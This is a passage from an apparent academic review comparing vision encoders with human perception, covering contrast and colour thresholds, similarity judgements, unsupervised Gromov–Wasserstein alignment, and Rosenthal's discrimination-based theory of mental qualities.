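To score each encoder, they took contrasts from half to twice the human threshold at many stripe widths, then calculated the rank correlation between these multiples and S. A score of 1 requires S to rise with contrast and to be the same at every width when the contrast is the same multiple of the human threshold. If people need a contrast of 0.5% at one width and 5% at another, an encoder that responded to contrast alone would score about 0.5.

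None of the encoders followed the human curve for detecting faint patterns. DINOv2 and the encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion were most sensitive to stripes of medium width, at least for grey patterns. OpenCLIP and SAM-2 responded very irregularly. Results for coloured stripes were generally less regular than for grey ones and lacked the shift towards coarser stripes that people show. Like people, all the encoders lost sensitivity as images got dimmer, but they lost it faster. Cai and colleagues suggest that the image format or a lack of dark detail in training photographs may explain the faster loss.

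Agreement was better for masking, in which a background pattern makes another pattern in front of it harder to see. As the background's contrast rose, the contrast the front pattern needed to change the states of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP by a given amount rose at roughly the human rate. This was especially clear when the background was random noise. Some versions of these encoders matched human masking at least as well as ColorVideoVDP, a program designed to model early human vision, though ColorVideoVDP did better on almost all the detection tests.

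Cai and colleagues suggest that natural photographs contain many patterns on top of other patterns but few barely visible stripes on a uniform background. The angle measure could also contribute to the result. If a strong background pattern makes the state vector longer, the same added change turns it less. Adding 0.1 at right angles to a vector of length 1 turns it by 5.7 degrees, but a vector of length 5 turns by only 1.1 degrees. The angle measure can't explain the whole result, because other encoders measured the same way did not match human masking well.

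They also tested contrast constancy. To people, clearly visible stripes of different widths appear to have about the same contrast, even though detection thresholds vary widely with width. Only DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly reproduced this, but both responded too weakly to very coarse stripes. An encoder can therefore differ greatly from people near threshold and still resemble them for patterns that are easy to see.

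Encoders that were larger or performed better on other tasks did not match people more closely. These encoders are older, so their scores may not apply to current ones. Cai and colleagues chose the angle as their distance measure because it agreed best with human data among the measures they tried. This choice may somewhat overstate the good matches, and it makes the failures harder to attribute to the distance measure.

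### Ten properties of early vision

Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*, proposed a broader test, first presented in 2022, that covers ten properties of human vision. These include sensitivity to different wavelengths, the effect of a background on perceived brightness, contrast sensitivity, and masking by patterns with similar energy, stripe width or orientation. Most of the properties concern how responses change with a stimulus, not thresholds alone.

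They applied it to three small models. BioMultiLayer has four stages based on existing knowledge of human vision, with some settings taken from experiments on people. PerceptNet has a similar structure but was trained to predict people's ratings of distorted images. Bio-U-Net uses the same kind of encoder as PerceptNet and was trained to label regions of street scenes. Their average correlations with human behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match, were 0.68, 0.26 and 0.20, respectively. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

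BioMultiLayer had an advantage because some of the tested properties were part of its design, but it also did well on properties that were not, such as the relative sensitivity to grey and coloured stripes. PerceptNet's low score is more surprising, because it was trained directly on human judgements of images. Adding a background pattern often made its response to a test pattern stronger, whereas a background makes the test pattern harder for people to see. Models fitted to human ratings also did poorly in the eigen-distortion experiment, so matching people's ratings of distorted photographs may not be enough to reproduce their visual sensitivities.

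A model can match human thresholds at one layer but not at another. BioMultiLayer's sensitivity to wavelength was human-like at its first layer but not at its fourth. For brightness, the fourth layer was more human-like than the first. Using one layer for all ten properties would underestimate the model, but choosing the best layer for each property would inflate its score, as it does for similarity measures.

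The choice of readout can also affect how closely a model's thresholds match human ones. Vila-Tomás and colleagues point out that the retina contains all the visual information that the rest of the brain uses, so a sufficiently complicated readout of the retina could imitate human behaviour. They kept their readout simple by using the straight-line distance between states, and their supplementary tests show that different readouts give different contrast sensitivity curves.

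A single average can also hide how a model fails. PerceptNet scored well on the order of its responses to red and green on different backgrounds, although the responses rose in nearly straight lines instead of levelling off as they do in people. Vila-Tomás and colleagues recommend looking at the response curves as well as the scores.

### Networks trained on the same task

Networks match people more closely when they are trained on the same task. Green, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Relate External Sensory Features to Internal Decisional Evidence*, asked people whether a briefly shown Gabor patch was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. In the first experiment, the patches had full contrast and were tilted by 0.4 to 2.4 degrees from a 45-degree line. Sensitivity (d′) rose in proportion to the tilt, by 0.78 per degree. With one patch per trial, a 75% success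 rate requires a d′ of about 1.35, so the threshold was about 1.7 degrees.

In the second experiment, the patches were faint, covered in visual noise and tilted by 7 to 42 degrees from vertical. Sensitivity stopped rising at about 14 degrees and then fell slightly. Accuracy stayed between 69% and 79%, so perfect scores do not explain why sensitivity stopped rising.

Green and colleagues then trained small networks with three, four or five layers on 10,000 noisy patches to make the same kind of judgement. They trained 30 copies of each design from different starting points. The random pixels in the images made the networks' outputs vary, so there was no need to add noise to the activations. The networks' sensitivity rose linearly for small tilts and levelled off for large ones, as in people. Increasing the tilt moved the average outputs for clockwise and anticlockwise patches further apart,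 up to a point, but did not change how much the outputs varied.

The straight line at small tilts is weak evidence of a resemblance, because almost any smooth response looks straight over a small enough range. The conditions also differed. People saw clear patches tilted from 45 degrees, while the networks judged faint, noisy ones tilted from vertical. The levelling off is a better test, and one standard model of nerve-cell populations did not predict it without further adjustment. But the networks' sensitivity peaked at about 7 degrees, half the human figure.

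These results suggest that learning to judge tilt in noisy images is enough to produce a curve of roughly the human shape. They provide little evidence about an encoder that has learned something else. Training on tilt favors keeping small differences in tilt, but not most other differences. Separating a cat at 1 degree from the same cat at 2 degrees does not help an encoder trained to name animals, and the encoder may do better by treating them alike. The match between a trained classifier and people judging scatterplots has the same limitation.

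The participants already had a visual system before the experiment, and they had 80 or 90 practice trials followed by 1,080 trials with feedback. An experimenter could imitate this with an encoder by keeping its weights fixed and training a simple readout on a similar number of Gabor patches. That would test whether the encoder's existing states support human-like judgements of tilt, which can't be tested with the networks trained from scratch.

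### Making the comparison fair

An experimenter who can choose different noise for every colour can give almost any encoder the same local metric as people, as long as the encoder responds to every direction of colour change. The match would then come entirely from the noise. A fair comparison needs a noise rule fixed in advance, such as equal noise in every unit, with one overall level for all colours. Researchers also need to fix the layer and the distance measure before the test, which they can do by choosing them with some of the human data and testing them on the rest.

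The images have to match what people saw, but an image file has no physical size or brightness. Cai and colleagues therefore assumed a screen with a peak brightness of 400 candelas per square metre and 60 pixels per degree of visual angle. Stripes that repeat every 15 pixels have 4 cycles per degree on that screen, but would have only 2 at 30 pixels per degree. Changing the assumed resolution would therefore shift the human curve relative to the encoder's, even with the same encoder.

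Ordinary image files can also be too coarse for measuring thresholds. Near mid-grey, one step out of 255 changes the luminance by about 1.7%, while people can detect contrasts well below 1% in good conditions. Cai and colleagues therefore modified the encoders to accept fractional pixel values. Ehab and colleagues do not say whether they did the same for their colour patches. Rounding to whole pixel values may matter less for colour, since *Color discrimination in action* found no sign that it limited people's measured colour thresholds in a virtual-reality experiment.

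Plain patches are also a problem because an image filled with one colour has no background and is unlike nearly every photograph in an encoder's training set. Human colour thresholds depend on the background the eyes have adapted to. Hong and colleagues found that thresholds were smallest near the grey of the background and grew as colours moved away from it, with most threshold ellipses pointing towards the grey. An encoder given only a uniform patch has no equivalent reference point. Showing people and encoders the same coloured object on the same background would at least give both the same information.

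Several studies compare encoders with formulas rather than with people. Cai and colleagues used a formula for contrast detection. The colour formula CIEDE2000 was designed for visible colour differences rather than thresholds. Hong and colleagues compared their measurements with three official colour formulas. The original 1976 version bore little resemblance to the human ellipses, while CIEDE2000 differed from them only modestly. CIEDE2000 is a reasonable first approximation, but an encoder could differ from it and still agree with some people.

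Better human data are available for colour. The map by Hong and colleagues gives a threshold in any direction for colours of equal brightness, and its predictions correlated with thresholds from separate trials at 0.84 on average. For wider coverage, *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* lists the three-dimensional measurements by Koenderink and colleagues, as well as 17 ellipses from 16 observers who viewed printed samples. MacAdam's famous ellipses came from only one observer.

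Human thresholds also depend on the experiment. Hong and colleagues drew MacAdam's ellipses at ten times their actual size and their own at twice actual size to make the two sets look similar, so their thresholds were about five times as large as his. MacAdam had measured how much repeated colour matches varied, while Hong and colleagues asked people to find the odd one out of three. They defined the threshold as 66.7% correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The virtual-reality experiment had four options, so halfway was 62.5%. Some other studies with four options use 79.4%, which gives larger thresholds for the same eyesight. Differences in the shape and direction of the ellipses are therefore harder to dismiss than a difference in overall size.

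People differ from one another too, so an average across observers might not describe any of them accurately. The thresholds of the eight participants in the study by Hong and colleagues agreed closely near grey but less well for colours further away, and in one region the directions of their ellipses varied considerably. The differences are larger for people with colour blindness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Characterization of Color Discrimination Thresholds in Deuteranopes*, have begun mapping the thresholds of people who lack one type of cone cell.

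With these data, an experimenter could give an encoder the same odd-one-out task. On each trial, the program would render two objects in the reference colour and one in a slightly different colour, each on the original grey background. It would add noise to the encoder's three resulting states and pick the state furthest from the other two. The experimenter could adjust the overall noise until the encoder's average threshold matched the human one, then compare the shapes and directions of the encoder's ellipses with those of the human ellipses at colours not used in the adjustment.

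The result would still need reference points. Random choices give a lower limit, and an untrained encoder or the raw pixel values show how much of the match arises without training. Another useful baseline is a simple model of the eye with three fixed colour channels and constant noise in each. This model would produce identical ellipses everywhere, whereas Hong and colleagues found that human ellipses vary. For the upper limit, the experimenter could compare each participant's ellipses with those of the other seven. An encoder that matched a participant as well as the other people did would be as close to human as this experiment could detect.

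## Comparing model similarity with human similarity judgements

An encoder can fail to match human thresholds but still match human judgements of larger differences, such as whether a cup is more like a bowl or a hammer. Researchers test this by comparing the encoder's dissimilarity matrix with a table of human similarity judgements. The encoder's distances are computed directly from its states, while the human judgements are reports, which also depend on the question, the other objects shown and what people know about the objects. An experimenter can ask people to ignore colour and judge only shape, but the distance between two encoder states always reflects every image property that affects them.

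### Ratings and odd ones out

The most direct task is to have people rate how different the two items in a pair look. Kawakita and colleagues used 93 colours, which form 4,278 pairs, and people rated the pairs from 0 to 7, with 7 the most different. Because the scale stops at 7, red and green may get the same rating as red and blue even if one pair looks further apart. An encoder's distances don't bunch up in the same way, so they can disagree with the human ratings of very different colours for reasons unrelated to vision.

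In another task, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. This requires no rating scale, and each choice implies that the other two pictures are the most similar pair. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million such choices for photographs of 1,854 objects. These objects form about 1.06 billion possible trios, so the choices cover at most 0.4% of them.

A statistical model therefore has to fill in the rest. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, gave each object a list of up to 70 numbers, none of them negative, and took the dot product of two lists as the similarity s of the two objects. In the usual version of this model, the probability that people pick k as the odd one out from i, j and k is

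P(k) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

If a dog and a wolf have a similarity of 2 and each has a similarity of 0 to a car, the car has a 79% probability of being the odd one out. A computer adjusts the lists until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The human table in such a study is therefore itself a model of the pooled choices of many participants.

### Order, context and knowledge

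Tversky's 1977 objection, that similarity can depend on the order of the comparison, came with an explanation. Most of his participants preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than that China is similar to North Korea. He proposed that people compare features, and that the features peculiar to the first item count for more than those peculiar to the second:

s(a, b) = θ·f(A∩B) − α·f(A−B) − β·f(B−A)

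Here A and B are the two sets of features, f measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose two countries share three features, the less familiar country has one more and the more familiar country has five more, and all the features are equally important. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of the less familiar country to the more familiar one is 2.0, while the similarity in the other direction is 0.4.

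No table of distances can reproduce this asymmetry. It rarely lowers an encoder's score, because experimenters average the two orders or show the items side by side. The limitation also comes more from using distance than from the states themselves. An asymmetrical rule, such as dividing the dot product of two states by the squared length of only the first, would give different values in the two directions for the same encoder.

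Similarity judgements also depend on the alternatives offered. When Tversky asked which country was most similar to Austria, people tended to choose Sweden if the other options were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary if Norway replaced Poland, because a different grouping stood out. The same is true of the odd-one-out task, since the third picture can make either colour or function the obvious basis for choosing. Averaging over many third pictures gives a stable similarity score, but the score depends on which objects are in the set.

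People also judge similarity using knowledge about objects that the picture doesn't show. Mukherjee and Rogers (2025), in *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, compared five networks with people's judgements of line drawings. For sketches of recognisable objects, the object's category dominated the judgements, and the networks' states added little to the prediction. For abstract drawings, the networks explained a significant part of the judgements that other predictors missed. How well an encoder appears to model human similarity judgements can therefore depend on whether people can name what they see.

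### Matching two maps without labels

RSA correlates two tables of distances whose items are already matched. Unsupervised alignment removes the item labels and tries to recover the matching from the distances alone. The studies below use Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which treats each map as a set of weighted points and searches for the best way to move the weight from one map to the other.

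It starts with the human table D and the model's table D′, each for the same n items in an unknown order. Every item has a weight of 1/n. A transport plan Γ is an n × n grid in which Γᵢₖ is the share of weight that human item i sends to model item k. Each row and each column of the grid must add up to 1/n. The aim is to minimise

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

over all i, j, k and l. If i goes to k and j goes to l, the plan pays a penalty unless i and j are as far apart in the human table as k and l are in the model's.

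In an example with three colours, the human and model tables both give distances of 2 between red and orange, 5 between orange and blue, and 6 between red and blue. Matching every colour to itself gives a mismatch of 0. Swapping red and orange gives a mismatch of only 0.44, because they have nearly the same distances to blue. Swapping orange and blue gives 7.1.

Three colours can be matched one-to-one in only six ways, but 93 can be matched in about 10¹⁴⁴, so a computer has to start from a random plan and improve it in small steps. It often gets stuck on a plan that no small step improves, although a much better one exists. Takahashi and colleagues therefore ran the search from 500 random starting plans for each model. They also subtracted εH(Γ) from the objective being minimised, where H is the entropy of the plan, which is high when each item spreads its weight over many partners. This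 term makes the search smoother. They varied ε between 0.0001 and 0.001 across attempts and kept the plan with the lowest objective value, calculated without the entropy term.

The labels are used only for scoring. An item counts as correctly matched if more of its weight goes to its true partner than to any other item, and the matching rate is the percentage of items correctly matched. A random one-to-one match gets one item right on average, regardless of the number of items, so the chance rate for 1,854 objects is 0.05%.

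### Why a high correlation is not enough

RSA and alignment are closely related. Expanding the square in the alignment objective leaves only one term that depends on the plan, the product of D and D′. If the plan pairs each item with a single partner and every item is at distance 0 from itself, the optimal plan is the relabelling that gives the highest Pearson correlation between the two tables. RSA calculates this correlation for the true labels, and alignment tests whether any other labelling would do at least as well.

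A model's similarities can correlate highly with people's even when the two share only broad categories. Suppose people judge three animals and three vehicles. Within each group, they place two members 1 apart and the third 2 from both, and they place every animal 6 from every vehicle. A model places all members of a group 2 apart and the groups 6 apart. The two tables of distances have a correlation of 0.99, although the model's table contains no information about which animals are most alike. When the tables are aligned using only these distances, shuffling the members of a group or exchanging the groups doesn't change the fit, so 72 matchings are equally good. Picking one at random gets one object in six right on average, which is chance level.

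Alignment can also fail when two maps are identical. The colour and shape encoder described earlier placed its four images at the corners of a square. A square can be turned or flipped onto itself in eight ways, all of which preserve the distances between corners exactly. Picking one of the eight at random gets one corner in four right on average, which is again chance, although RSA gives a correlation of 1. Twelve evenly spaced hues on a perfect colour circle would have 24 such solutions. The inverted-spectrum argument in the next section also relies on this kind of symmetry. A low matching rate can thus mean that the maps differ, that they are too symmetrical, or that the search stopped too early.

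The close match between people's and GPT-4's colour ratings, described earlier, showed that human colour judgements are lopsided enough for the method to work.

### Everyday objects

Takahashi and colleagues compared people's judgements of the 1,854 objects with 27 networks, measuring each network's distances at its final layers. Some networks learned from labelled photographs. Others learned without labels, either by bringing together the states of two altered copies of one image and separating them from those of other images (contrastive learning) or by filling in hidden patches, as a masked autoencoder (MAE) does. A third group learned first without labels and then with them. The remaining trained networks were CLIP models, which learn to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. Three untrained networks served as a baseline.

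A CLIP model, given as an example of a good match, matched 486 objects correctly (26.2%), compared with one expected by chance. Many of its errors paired an object with a related one. The table gives approximate results for the lowest-cost plans, and its last two columns cover the best models in each group.

| Training | Correlation of distances (RSA) | Best matching rates | Best category matching rates |
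|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.4 | 10% | Over 40% |
| No labels, contrastive | 0.4 | Chance | Chance (15%) |
| No labels, masked autoencoder | 0.1 | Chance | Chance (15%) |
| No labels, then labels | 0.45 (0.25 for the masked autoencoder) | 10% | Over 40% |
| Images with captions (CLIP) | 0.5 | 20–26% | 50% |

The category rate counts a match as correct if it places the object in the right group out of 20 broad ones, such as animals, tools or furniture. Networks trained with labels and contrastive networks trained without them were about equally human-like by RSA, but they differed under alignment, where one contrastive network matched 0% of the objects.

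Takahashi and colleagues conclude that linguistic information, which they take to include class labels, is critical for a detailed match, but the evidence is less uniform than that suggests. They single out three of the eight CLIP models, and most of the other networks trained with labels or captions were near chance on the lowest-cost plan. Each of the three learned from fewer captioned images than another CLIP model of the same design that did not stand out. More language data evidently did not guarantee a better match, although with so few models, luck in the search may also have affected the results.

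They also report the best matching rate among the 500 attempts for each network. By this measure, most networks with labels or captions reached about 10%, and most exceeded 40% for categories. This figure needs more caution because choosing the best attempt requires the right answers. When a network's lowest-cost plan was near chance, the search had found a better match, but a wrong one fitted the distances more closely, so someone without the right answers would have kept the wrong one.

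The best network trained without labels reached 1.46% on this measure, or 27 objects. Takahashi and colleagues describe that as chance level, but the best of 500 random one-to-one matches should get only about five. Contrastive networks also reached about 25% for categories, and clusters of their states agreed with human categories about as well as those of networks trained with labels. So these networks have some human-like order, mostly at the level of broad groups.

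The task favours language. Takahashi and colleagues note that choosing the odd one out from three distinct objects encourages people to think about what the objects are rather than how they look. A network that groups lemons with tennis balls might judge appearance well and still score lower. The networks differed in design and training images as well as training method. The comparison has lower baselines, chance and the untrained networks, but no upper one. Measuring how often two separate groups of people agree would show how much of the gap between 26.2% and 100% a perfect model could close.

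*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026) reports that fine-grained alignment with human similarity judgements is uniformly high across the models it tested. This need not contradict the results of Takahashi and colleagues, who use "fine-grained" differently. In the 2026 paper's terms, fine-grained alignment concerns how things look and coarse-grained alignment concerns their meaning. For Takahashi and colleagues, a fine-grained match identifies the individual object in a table that largely reflects meaning.

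### Colours

Knowledge of objects should matter less when comparing colours. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) found that the colour similarities of convolutional networks and vision transformers differed strikingly from people's judgements in an online survey. In a preprint of December 2025, Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with human similarity judgements of 93 colours. This study used both RSA and Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, according to Igali and Shamoi's *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026). Ehab and colleagues write that only the CLIP models in the study matched the human structure in detail.

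That agrees with the result for objects, but Igali and Shamoi reached a different ranking with a different human reference, so the captions may not explain both results. Their reference was a colour-naming survey of 2,496 participants, which gives each colour a degree of membership in each of 86 overlapping categories. A dark red might belong partly to red and partly to black. Two colours count as similar if their memberships are similar. They showed 330 standard colours to 11 vision transformers, both as flat patches and as shaded spheres.

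Masked autoencoders, the worst of the trained networks on objects, came out on top. For spheres, their distances had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human table, against 0.58 for the best of the others. Since colours with similar names also tend to lie close together in any reasonable colour space, Igali and Shamoi then removed the part of the agreement that ordinary colour distance could explain. If ρ₁ is the model's correlation with the naming table, ρ₂ its correlation with CIEDE2000 distances and ρ₃ the correlation between those two references, what remains is

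(ρ₁ − ρ₂ρ₃) / √[(1 − ρ₂²)(1 − ρ₃²)]

If ρ₁ = 0.5 and the other two correlations are both 0.7, for example, the partial correlation is only 0.02. After controlling for colour distance, the masked autoencoders had correlations of up to 0.47, and the best of the other models had 0.28. OpenCLIP's correlation fell from 0.44 to −0.03, so its agreement with human naming was no greater than would be expected from colour distance alone.

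Part of the explanation may be that the networks associate colour with different parts of an image. On photographs in which people had named the colours of the main object and the background, readouts from the language-trained encoders were best at the object's colour, and those from the masked autoencoders were best at the background's. Plain patches contain no object, and the original CLIP models matched the naming table considerably better for spheres than for patches (0.56 against 0.40 for the smaller model), while the masked autoencoders' match hardly changed.

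The naming reference gives the same distance to any two colours with no category in common, so it can't rank most pairs of clearly different colours, which are the pairs where similarity ratings are informative. The encoders also formed their final vectors differently. The masked autoencoders' vector was an average over patches, which may suit a uniform colour, but they still came out ahead at nearly every layer when all the networks used the same averaging. Until someone tests the same encoders against both kinds of human data, the claim that CLIP is closest to human colour similarity applies only to one set of judgements.

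Two other studies give language a smaller role. *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) used an odd-one-out task with colours and found that networks trained only on images accounted for about 80% of the human data, while vision-language models accounted for much of the rest. *Alignment and Refinement* (2026), a conference abstract on 21 networks, concludes that language strengthens a network's faint existing colour distinctions rather than creating new categories. On that view, captions could raise an encoder's match with people by changing the size of colour differences it already represents.

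### Fitting a model to the judgements

If an encoder has the right distinctions in the wrong proportions, a researcher can correct the proportions. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) showed that network representations of natural images came closer to human ones after an adjustment of this kind, and that the adjusted versions helped to predict how people learn new categories. The adjustment gives each unit a weight:

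sᵢⱼ = Σ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

Here fᵢₖ is the activation of unit k for image i. A regression finds the weights that best reproduce the human similarities, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

Reweighting the units of the colour and shape encoder can change how well its map matches human judgements. Suppose people's judgements form the 3-by-1 rectangle, with colour differences three times as large as shape differences. The encoder's square has a correlation of only 0.56 with that rectangle. Giving the colour unit a weight of 9 turns the square into the rectangle and raises the correlation to 1. Now suppose people's judgements form the original square, and take the version of the encoder with a large third unit that the next layer does not use. Its table has a correlation of −1 with the human one, the worst possible score. Giving the third unit a weight of 0 makes the match perfect.

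After the fit, the good encoder and the terrible one have the same map. The fitted map shows that a linear readout can recover the distinctions people make, but it doesn't show how strongly the encoder itself separated them, because the human data determined the proportions. Judging that requires the score before fitting. Scoring an untrained network after the same fitting is also useful, since a large random network may retain enough information about the image for the fit to succeed.

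The number of weights makes overfitting a risk. For an encoder with 512 outputs, a fit with one weight per output has 512 weights, and one that can also mix outputs has 512 × 512 = 262,144. Testing on new pairs of the same images does not rule out overfitting, because each image has already influenced the weights.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023) found, in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, that a linear transformation learned from one set of human similarity judgements substantially improved the networks' match with two other sets, so the transformation had captured more than the quirks of one experiment. Before any fitting, a network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched people, while its training data and training objective had a much larger effect. The networks represented concepts such as food and animals well, but not royal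 or sports-related objects.

Fitting to broad judgements can also damage finer distinctions that the judgements didn't cover. If people only compared dogs with chairs, nothing in the regression keeps breeds of dog apart. Adding a penalty for changing which images are each other's nearest neighbours can help, because the fit then rearranges the large groups and leaves the detail inside them mostly unchanged.

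Other work changes the encoder instead of adding weights afterwards. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues trained existing encoders further on human similarity judgements and found that they did better than the originals on many other visual tasks. This is good evidence that human judgements contain useful information. However, a map of a retrained encoder can't be used as a map of the original.

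The most elaborate fitted model here dates from September 2026. Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026), in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, modelled people who see a reference image and two altered versions and choose the one closer to the reference. They left a network called CORnet-S unchanged. Its four blocks correspond roughly to successive visual areas of the primate brain, and its pooled activations B(x) give up to 960 numbers per image. A fitted linear map reduces these to a few dimensions, and each viewing of an image is a random draw around the resulting point:

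Z(x) ~ N(WB(x) + b, Σ(x))

On each simulated trial, the model draws one point for each of the three images and chooses the alternative whose point is closer to the reference's. Repeating this gives a probability for each answer, so the model can reproduce disagreement as well as the majority choice. The model includes both the noise needed for thresholds and the distances needed for similarity.

Disagreement between people limits how well any model can match their judgements. If 80% of people choose the first picture, a model that always chooses it agrees with a random person 80% of the time, while two random people agree with each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). On BAPPS, a large set of judgements of distortions such as blur, the observer model agreed with people 68.8% of the time. People agreed with each other 73.1% of the time, and the maximum possible for any model was 79.7%.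 On PieAPP, another set of distortions, the observer model agreed with people 71.0% of the time, slightly more than the 68.7% between people.

For judgements about distortions, using more than about ten dimensions generally gave no improvement. Judgements about what images depict needed roughly ten times as many dimensions and depended more on the network's last block. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that people construct different perceptual spaces for different tasks. A simpler possibility is that people have one large space and attend to different parts of it. We can't tell which is right from people's choices alone, but in either case there is no single human similarity map for an encoder to match.

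The same study gives a rough measure of how much fitting to human judgements helps. On NIGHTS, a set of judgements about variations of generated images, distances from DINOv3, OpenCLIP and CLIP predicted 84–85% of choices without any such fitting. The observer model predicted 85.9%, and DreamSim, which was trained on judgements of this kind, predicted 95.7%. Most of DreamSim's advantage of about ten points came from that training. The observer model's fitted noise, Σ(x), can vary from image to image, so, as with thresholds, some of the model's success may come from the noise rather than from where the network places the images.

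### Good predictions from different features

Even an unfitted match can mislead, because many features occur together in uncontrolled photographs and a network can predict people's responses from features that people don't use. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argued against the common view that deep networks are the best models of biological vision. That view rests largely on how well networks classify photographs and predict human errors and brain activity. Bowers and colleagues object that the datasets used to show this don't test which features are responsible for the good predictions.

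Suppose every triangle in an experiment is red and every circle is green. People judge the pictures by shape alone, and the encoder responds to colour alone, but the two tables of distances between pictures have a correlation of 1. If the experimenter adds a green triangle and a red circle, so that there is one picture of each kind, the correlation falls to −0.5, even though neither the people nor the encoder has changed. Adding more red triangles and green circles would never have revealed that they were responding to different features.

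Gromov–Wasserstein alignment does not solve this problem, because it uses the same distances. A 26.2% match on photographs of objects is unlikely to arise by chance, but an encoder could achieve it using textures and typical backgrounds that happen to vary in the same way as the properties people care about.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for the concern. The study put a network through the same kind of similarity experiment as people and extracted the dimensions that best explained each set of answers. Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, such as white, round, transparent or food-related, but closer comparison showed that the network arrived at them by largely different strategies. A dimension that fits the label "food-related" on most photographs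 can therefore still depend on something other than food.

In *A deep new look at color*, one of the replies the journal printed alongside the objection, de Vries, Flachot and colleagues (2023) argue from colour research that Bowers and colleagues misrepresent what is known about colour perception and are mistaken about the type of model the field needs. They add that researchers are already resolving several of the shortcomings. This is a fair defence of the research programme, and the colour studies above do use controlled patches and spheres, but it doesn't answer the objection to any particular similarity score that comes only from ordinary photographs.

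A fairly simple control for the object study would be to show the 1,854 objects again with different colours and backgrounds, collect new odd-one-out choices, and repeat the alignment. If people's choices barely changed but the CLIP model's matching rate fell sharply, the original match would have depended on colour and background. If the rate stayed about the same, those two explanations could be ruled out, and the next experiment could test texture.

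## What such a map shows about mental qualities

Even if an encoder's colour thresholds and similarities matched a person's, including on new images, we still wouldn't know whether its states have mental qualities, the properties by which seeing red differs from seeing green. Recent accounts of mental qualities mostly start from people's judgements about their own experience, which an encoder can't supply. Rosenthal's theory starts from discrimination instead, so it gives the most direct way to get from a map of thresholds to a claim about mental qualities.

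### From discrimination to mental qualities

Rosenthal's argument has four steps:

1. A perceiver can tell two stimuli apart only if they produce different mental qualities in that perceiver.
2. A perceiver can tell stimuli apart without being conscious of the difference, or even of the stimuli.
3. Mental qualities can therefore occur without consciousness, and a theory can identify them by their role in perception.
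4. JNDs are the finest differences a perceiver can detect, so a map built from them includes every difference between that perceiver's mental qualities.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. Rosenthal reasons that if a crimson chip and a scarlet chip produced exactly the same quality in someone, that person could not tell them apart by looking. He adds that we describe mental qualities by what they let us detect, so the quality of seeing red is the one that lets us pick out red things.

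The map starts as a map of stimuli because an experimenter can control and repeat them. Rosenthal then assigns a quality to each distinguishable stimulus. The match between stimulus and quality can vary. For example, a grey banana can look yellowish because people know what colour bananas are. But the map only has to include the qualities a person can have, not predict which will occur on a given occasion.

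Rosenthal explains last how an experience seems to the person. He holds that what it is like to see red is how things seem when one sees something red, so appearances also have places on the map of discriminations. But he takes for granted that things appear to the person at all. Explaining that requires a separate theory of consciousness, and he proposes that a state is conscious when the person is aware of being in it. A map of thresholds alone therefore can't show that any of the mapped states are conscious, even in a human being.

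### Evidence that discrimination is finer than appearance

Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, describes an experiment by Diana Raffman in which people compared adjacent colour patches. Some neighbours were identical, and others differed by less than a conscious just noticeable difference. Whenever someone judged two neighbours to be the same, a disk appeared, and the person adjusted its colour to match them. The participants' settings roughly tracked the wavelengths of the patches, even though they had judged each pair identical. Rosenthal concludes that their conscious colour qualities had unconscious aspects, which guided the matching.

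A simpler explanation is that a choice between "same" and "different" discards any difference too small to change the answer, while a continuous setting keeps it. A trend across many settings can then emerge from differences that nobody could reliably detect in a single pair. The participants may also have faintly noticed some differences but been too cautious to report them. Rosenthal's general answer to worries about caution is that caution affects consciousness itself. On his view, a perception is conscious only if the person takes themselves to be perceiving, so a more cautious person has fewer conscious perceptions. Anyone who thinks people can experience something without being confident enough to report it will reject this answer.

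Other experiments use stimuli that people barely see or don't see at all. Arnaud Beauny and colleagues flashed images for less than a thousandth of a second, and participants could tell that something had appeared but not what it was. When they had to guess, they identified the images well above chance. Rosenthal also cites work in which people guessed the colours of hidden stimuli with over 80% accuracy while reporting that they had not seen them. He finds a result from Liam Norman and colleagues most decisive. In their experiment, an unseen stimulus influenced the processing of a visible one when the two had the same surface colour. Rosenthal argues that the unconscious state must have had a colour quality too, since it matched the conscious state in that respect.

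One could object that this is unconscious brain processing and not mental at all. Rosenthal replies that if such processing could explain unconscious discrimination, it could also explain conscious discrimination, and conscious qualities would have no role. This doesn't follow, because conscious and unconscious discrimination could depend on different processes, just as a house's lights can run on a backup generator during a power cut and on the mains supply the rest of the time.

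### The case against introspective judgements

Rosenthal distrusts people's judgements of their own experiences because nobody can check them. An experimenter can show the same patch a hundred times but can't ensure that it produces the same quality each time. Testing a judgement that two experiences were alike would require independent evidence of which qualities occurred. According to Rosenthal, the only such evidence is how well the person discriminates stimuli.

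He adds that people were slower and less accurate, and found the task harder, when experimenters asked them to match how colours looked to them instead of the colours of the objects. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because these are different tasks and one may be harder than the other.

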